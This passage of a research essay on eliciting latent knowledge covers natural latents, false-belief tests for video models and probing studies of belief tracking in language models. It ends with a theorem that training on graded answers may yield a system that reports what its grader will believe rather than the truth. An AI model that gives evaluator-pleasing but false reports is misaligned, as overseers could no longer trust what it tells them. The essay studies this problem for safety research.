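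Other models seem to merge states that a perfect predictor would have to distinguish. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained models on move sequences from the board game Othello. The models' top choice for the next move was legal at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained them further to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal next moves as the true one. Two such boards can lead to different games, so remembering the difference would help predict later moves. This experiment measured how the models adapted to a new task, while Shai and colleagues looked for information with a linear readout. A model may therefore contain information about the board but make little use of it when learning something new.

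The limit also affects the vault example. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must in some sense know about tampering if it correctly predicts the footage that follows. The argument is convincing for the tampering itself, because tampering changes what the camera records. But to predict the output of a camera stuck on an old image, a model needs to know only that the camera is stuck, not whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. In that case a direct translator might have nothing to report about the diamond, and choosing the right reporter would not help.

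Real thefts usually leave some trace. Another camera may film the thief leaving, or the diamond may turn up at an auction. Training on many sources therefore pushes a model to keep track of the diamond more than training on a single camera does, though the push is weak if such traces are rare in the training data.

### Will different models share a variable for the diamond?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one model's variable must be recoverable from another's. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

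- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, has an example. Alice draws green and purple lines and gives Bob a copy of only the green ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines satisfy both conditions because each picture shows them and the two pictures have nothing else in common.

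Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. This includes Λ, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so Bob's variable must determine Λ too. They also prove the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own, because Bob could use either one as his variable. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

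Their examples include the temperature of a gas, which one can estimate from any sizeable part of it, and whatever stays constant in a system while everything else gets scrambled. An object that passes behind a screen may be another. If the object is a red ball, the frames before and after both show it, and it explains much of what they have in common. This is some reason to expect that different models trained on long enough videos will have a recoverable variable for the ball.

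The swapped diamond is much less promising. After the suspicious visitor, the uncertainty about whether the vault contains the real diamond is 0.47 bits. Looking at the footage reduces it only to 0.45 bits, but redundancy requires it to be almost zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this variable if one of the two observables is the footage. It might apply if each observable were a test that identifies a diamond, such as weighing it or measuring its hardness, but both models would then have to predict the results of those tests.

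The approach as a whole also faces objections. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem requires the two reasoners to agree about the observables. That agreement may be missing when an AI is useful because it predicts things that people can't, although it has to cover only the observables in question. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that the research relies on too few worked examples and connects them too loosely to the mathematics. The broader hope, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds will arrive at the same concepts. Lorell accepts in *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?* that the hypothesis fails if human concepts are unnatural in some important way. *The Plan*, a 2025 progress update on this research, says that natural latents are arguably the only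 rigorous foothold on the problem so far, but that the researchers' main focus has moved elsewhere.

Christiano and colleagues raise the related worry that the best predictive model might have no part corresponding to "diamond" at all. The theorem partly addresses this worry where its conditions hold, because the diamond variable must still be computable from whatever replaced it. But the theorem does not provide a way to find that computation. An engineer who searched for it using scenes that people can label would again have to rule out the human simulator, which gives the same answers in all of those scenes.

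## Can such a test tell the object apart from what an observer believes?

Suppose a video model passes the tests described so far. It predicts a ball when the screen drops, and changing one internal variable from "left" to "right" moves the predicted ball. That variable might represent where the ball is, or where a person watching the video would think it is. In an ordinary hidden-object test, that person would see exactly what the model receives, so the two locations always match and no score can show which one the variable represents.

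As the vault example showed, a test can tell the object apart from what an observer believes only if it uses scenes in which the model has evidence that the observer lacks. Developmental psychologists have used such scenes since the 1980s to find out at what age children understand that another person can be wrong.

### False beliefs

In the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, but three-year-olds usually choose the box.

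*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) writes a similar test as a short program. A friend sees a closed candy box that contains a pencil. If the program has one variable for the contents and another for what the friend thinks they are, it predicts that the friend will guess candy. With only one variable for both, it predicts, as three-year-olds do, that the friend will guess the pencil.

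A child who fails this test gives the marble's real location when asked where Sally thinks it is. For a system guarding a diamond, the dangerous mistake is to report where the owner thinks the diamond is instead of where it really is. The same scenes can reveal either mistake if the tester asks both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

Researchers can also run the test without asking questions. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult reached for a toy in its new location without having seen it moved there. Attempts to replicate findings of this kind have had mixed results. Researchers could still give a video model a similar test, using a surprise score in place of looking time.

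### Six scenes with two cups

A version for video models could start with a ball under the left of two cups. An observer watches the table on a monitor connected to an overhead camera. The model receives video of the whole room, including the cups, the monitor and the observer. In some scenes a hand moves the ball to the right cup, and in some the observer is out of the room at the time, which gives four combinations.

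In two further scenes, the ball stays where it is, but someone connects the monitor to a recording of a hand moving the ball to the right cup. The observer either knows nothing about this or watched the person do it. All six scenes end with both cups down.

| Event | Observer | Ball | Observer's belief | Monitor's last view of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball stays | watching | left | left | left |
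| Ball stays | away | left | left | left |
| Ball moves | watching | right | right | right |
| Ball moves | away | right | left | right |
| Recording shows a move | fooled | left | right | right |
| Recording shows a move | knows about it | left | left | right |

In the first four scenes, the observer's belief matches the ball's location three times, so a readout of the belief would score 75% on where the ball is. A readout of the monitor would score 100%. With all six scenes, each readout would score 67%, and any two of the last three columns differ in two scenes. An average can still hide a consistent failure, so testers should report each scene separately. They should also run mirror-image versions so that a bias towards one side doesn't raise the score.

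Each scene can end with someone lifting the cups, which tests the model's prediction about the ball, or with the observer reaching for a cup, which tests its prediction about the observer. If the ball moved from left to right while the observer was away, the model's surprise should be higher when the ball appears on the left than on the right, and higher when the observer reaches right than left. A model trained without videos of people searching for things might fail the second test but still track the ball's location.

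The same scene allows a stricter test of the model's internal variables. After the observer comes back, a researcher changes the variable thought to represent the ball's position from right to left. The model should predict a ball under the left cup, and its prediction of the observer's reach should stay the same. Changing the variable thought to represent the observer's belief should affect only the predicted reach. If either edit changes both predictions, the researcher has not separated the two variables.

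### What language models do with stories

The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They trained linear probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement about the milk was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor would think it was true, but on a small group in the middle layers they reached over 80% accuracy.

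They then pushed the activity of selected heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for the character, false in fact". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The model got both versions right in 58% of stories, up from 31%, so the push did more than exchange one kind of error for another. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect. The scored questions were all about characters' beliefs and actions, so the results don't show whether the model could still have identified which milk was really in the pitcher.

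A model's representation of the true situation may also be more robust than its representation of other people's beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which the former stayed fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changed, while the latter shifted even with changes that should not have mattered.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out in more detail how a model arrives at its answer. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character could not have seen what went into a container. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 92% when it did.

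The researchers' main method was to run the model on two stories and copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other. They used 80 pairs of stories for each experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly. The results fit a procedure with four steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores that drink's mark along with the marks of the matching character and container.
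3. When a question names a character and a container, it uses their marks to find the mark of the right drink.
4. It uses the drink's mark to fetch the word itself.

The researchers call each act of fetching stored information a lookback. The best evidence for this account is an answer that is correct for neither story. The correct answer is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. When the researchers copied the activity at the end of the prompt from the other story into the original at any of layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied activity evidently represented "first drink" rather than "tea". Copying from after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs.

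The model uses another lookback to bring in information about who saw what. Prakash and colleagues give an example in which Bob fills a bottle with coffee and Carla cannot observe him, so the right answer about Carla's belief is "unknown". When they copied in the model's activity from a story where Carla can observe Bob, the answer changed to "coffee". This worked in layers 10 to 23 if they copied the activity for the sentence about visibility, and after layer 31 if they copied it for the question and answer words. In between, they had to copy both. The model therefore seems to store the fact that Carla saw Bob separately and use it when it answers.

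These stories correspond only loosely to the table above. Each container is filled once, so a character either knows its contents or has no belief about them. No character in the main stories is ever wrong, so the model never has to keep a real location apart from a conflicting belief. However, the researchers report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters can be wrong. As in the earlier study of boxes and their contents, the model may not have a finished "Carla's belief" variable before the question.

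Two more recent studies come closer to a conflict between belief and reality. *Mechanist* (2026) describes two separable groups of attention heads. In one example, James falsely believes that antibiotics treat malaria, and strengthening one of the groups helped the model answer correctly when asked about reality. But the correct answer there is general medical knowledge, not the location of an object in a scene.

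Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They found heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Their tests also covered false photographs, which show a scene as it was before something changed. This result is encouraging for the last two scenes in the table, because a model needs some information about the world itself to detect such a difference. It may also make the edits harder, since changing what the model stores about the observer's belief could affect what it stores about the picture.

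### The nearest test on video

No published study seems to have run the full design on a model that predicts video. Xie and Alanwar's two-world scenes, for example, contain no observer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, which tested multimodal language models on a simple grid world seen from above. A white triangle enters a red room while a yellow one watches. The yellow triangle goes into a green room and either leaves the door open or closes it. The white triangle then moves to a purple room, and the model has to identify where the yellow triangle thinks the white one is.

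The answer is purple if the door is open and red if it is closed. The white triangle represents the hidden object. It always moves, so the experiment covers only the two scenes in the table where the ball moves. The researchers gave the models seven frames from each video.

| Model | Input | Door open (%) | Door closed (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | video and text | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
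| GPT-4o | video | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | video | 50.8 | 48.2 | 0.4 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, steered | video | 54.4 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| People | video | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 |

GPT-4o's perfect score with the door closed is misleading, because with the same input it also chose the red room nearly every time the door was open. With video alone, it named the same room for both versions in 88.8% of pairs, and so got exactly one right. It got both wrong as often as both right, so the door did not usefully change its answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

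Li and colleagues also trained probes on the models' attention heads and used them to steer the models' answers. With video alone, steering raised LLaVA-Next-Video's score for getting both versions right from 0.4% to 16.4%, still below the 25% expected from independent guesses. The results for Qwen2-VL are inconsistent. With video and text, the steered model reportedly got 60.4% right with the door open and 97.4% with it closed. Those scores imply that it got both versions right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%.

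The probes are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained the probes on scenes with the door closed, to distinguish runs on the yellow triangle's view from runs on the full view. The yellow triangle's view masks everything beyond the door, so a probe could succeed by detecting the mask.

Other benchmarks test parts of the problem by asking questions. One task in *SpatialToM* (2026) asks a model to work out from a series of images which object another agent never had in view. A system would need this ability to fill in the "observer's belief" column. In one task in *CoMMET* (2026), a child looks for an object in the wrong one of two places, and the model has to infer where it really is. Models sometimes named a third place or said that the location was unknown. *CoMMET* concludes that models do not reliably distinguish reality from belief in this task.

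### Can training on answers guarantee honesty?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the seemingly simpler method of asking a system where the ball is and rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee an honest system, even if every reward during training is correct.

They represent the situation as a graph of variables with arrows for cause and effect. The variables include the facts about the world, the system's answer and its reward. The reward can't depend directly on facts that the developers can't observe. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value that the system itself considers most probable:

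P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes), for every other value y′.

An honest answer can still be wrong. In the example of the half-lifted screen, the probability that the ball was still there fell to 0.43, so an honest system would answer "gone" and be wrong 43% of the time. Friedl and colleagues show that honest answers are also true when a system is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer.

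The same difficulty arose with the vault's direct translator and human simulator. Suppose the observer in the table grades the answers and training uses only the first three scenes. A system that reports the ball's location and one that reports what the observer will think both get full marks, so training that selects only for high marks may produce either. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is a general version of this argument. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator, because the grader need not be human.

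Adding the fourth scene, where the ball moves while the observer is away, makes the problem worse if the same observer grades it. If that scene makes up 5% of training, an honest system gets 95% of the marks, while the simulator gets 100%. A second theorem states that if the grader makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator. Testers can avoid this by having someone who saw the ball move grade that scene, but the first theorem then applies to whatever would fool the new grader.

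The impossibility theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no doubt about what "the ball" refers to.
- The system is never mistaken about its own observations.
- The grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
- The training method has no preference among systems that do equally well in training.

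The second theorem also requires that the system's answer doesn't affect the world beyond its own reward. This condition is more realistic for a system that only answers questions than for one that also operates the vault.

The last item in the list is the easiest to doubt. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and an honest system might be simpler to learn. The theorem shows only that a simulator may result, not how likely that is, so it is compatible with training that nearly always produces honest systems. But a developer who relies on this needs evidence about what training favours, which good marks can't provide.

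The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers may differ inside, and a probe or an edit might reveal the difference. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Their result neither rules out the tests described above nor shows that they work. A probe fitted on the first three scenes has the same problem as the system, and researchers can check the effects of an edit only in scenes they understand.

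### What a pass would leave open

Passing all six scenes would show that a model can separate a ball's location from one observer's belief about it. This ability might not carry over to other objects, since V-JEPA 2's encoder kept track of a ball in a drawn box but nearly lost a coin in a real hand. The ball variable might also mean only "there is a ball here", in which case it would not change if someone replaced the ball with an identical one. The difference between the original and its replacement matters when someone swaps a diamond for a fake. Testers could add a scene with a visible swap and check whether the model distinguishes the original ball from its replacement.

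The test also depends on the testers knowing where the object is. In a simulation they do, because the program records every position. On film, if a trick fools the testers, they will record the wrong answer, and a model that tracked the object correctly will seem to fail.

Friedl and colleagues describe a similar problem with computer code. An engineer labels ordinary programs, and the system then has to judge programs whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

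As a partial check, one group of people can label the scenes used to fit a probe, and a second group, who have an extra camera, can then test the probe on scenes that fooled the first group. As with better labels for the vault, passing this test shows that the probe doesn't repeat the first group's beliefs, but the probe could still be fooled by scenes that would also fool the second group.
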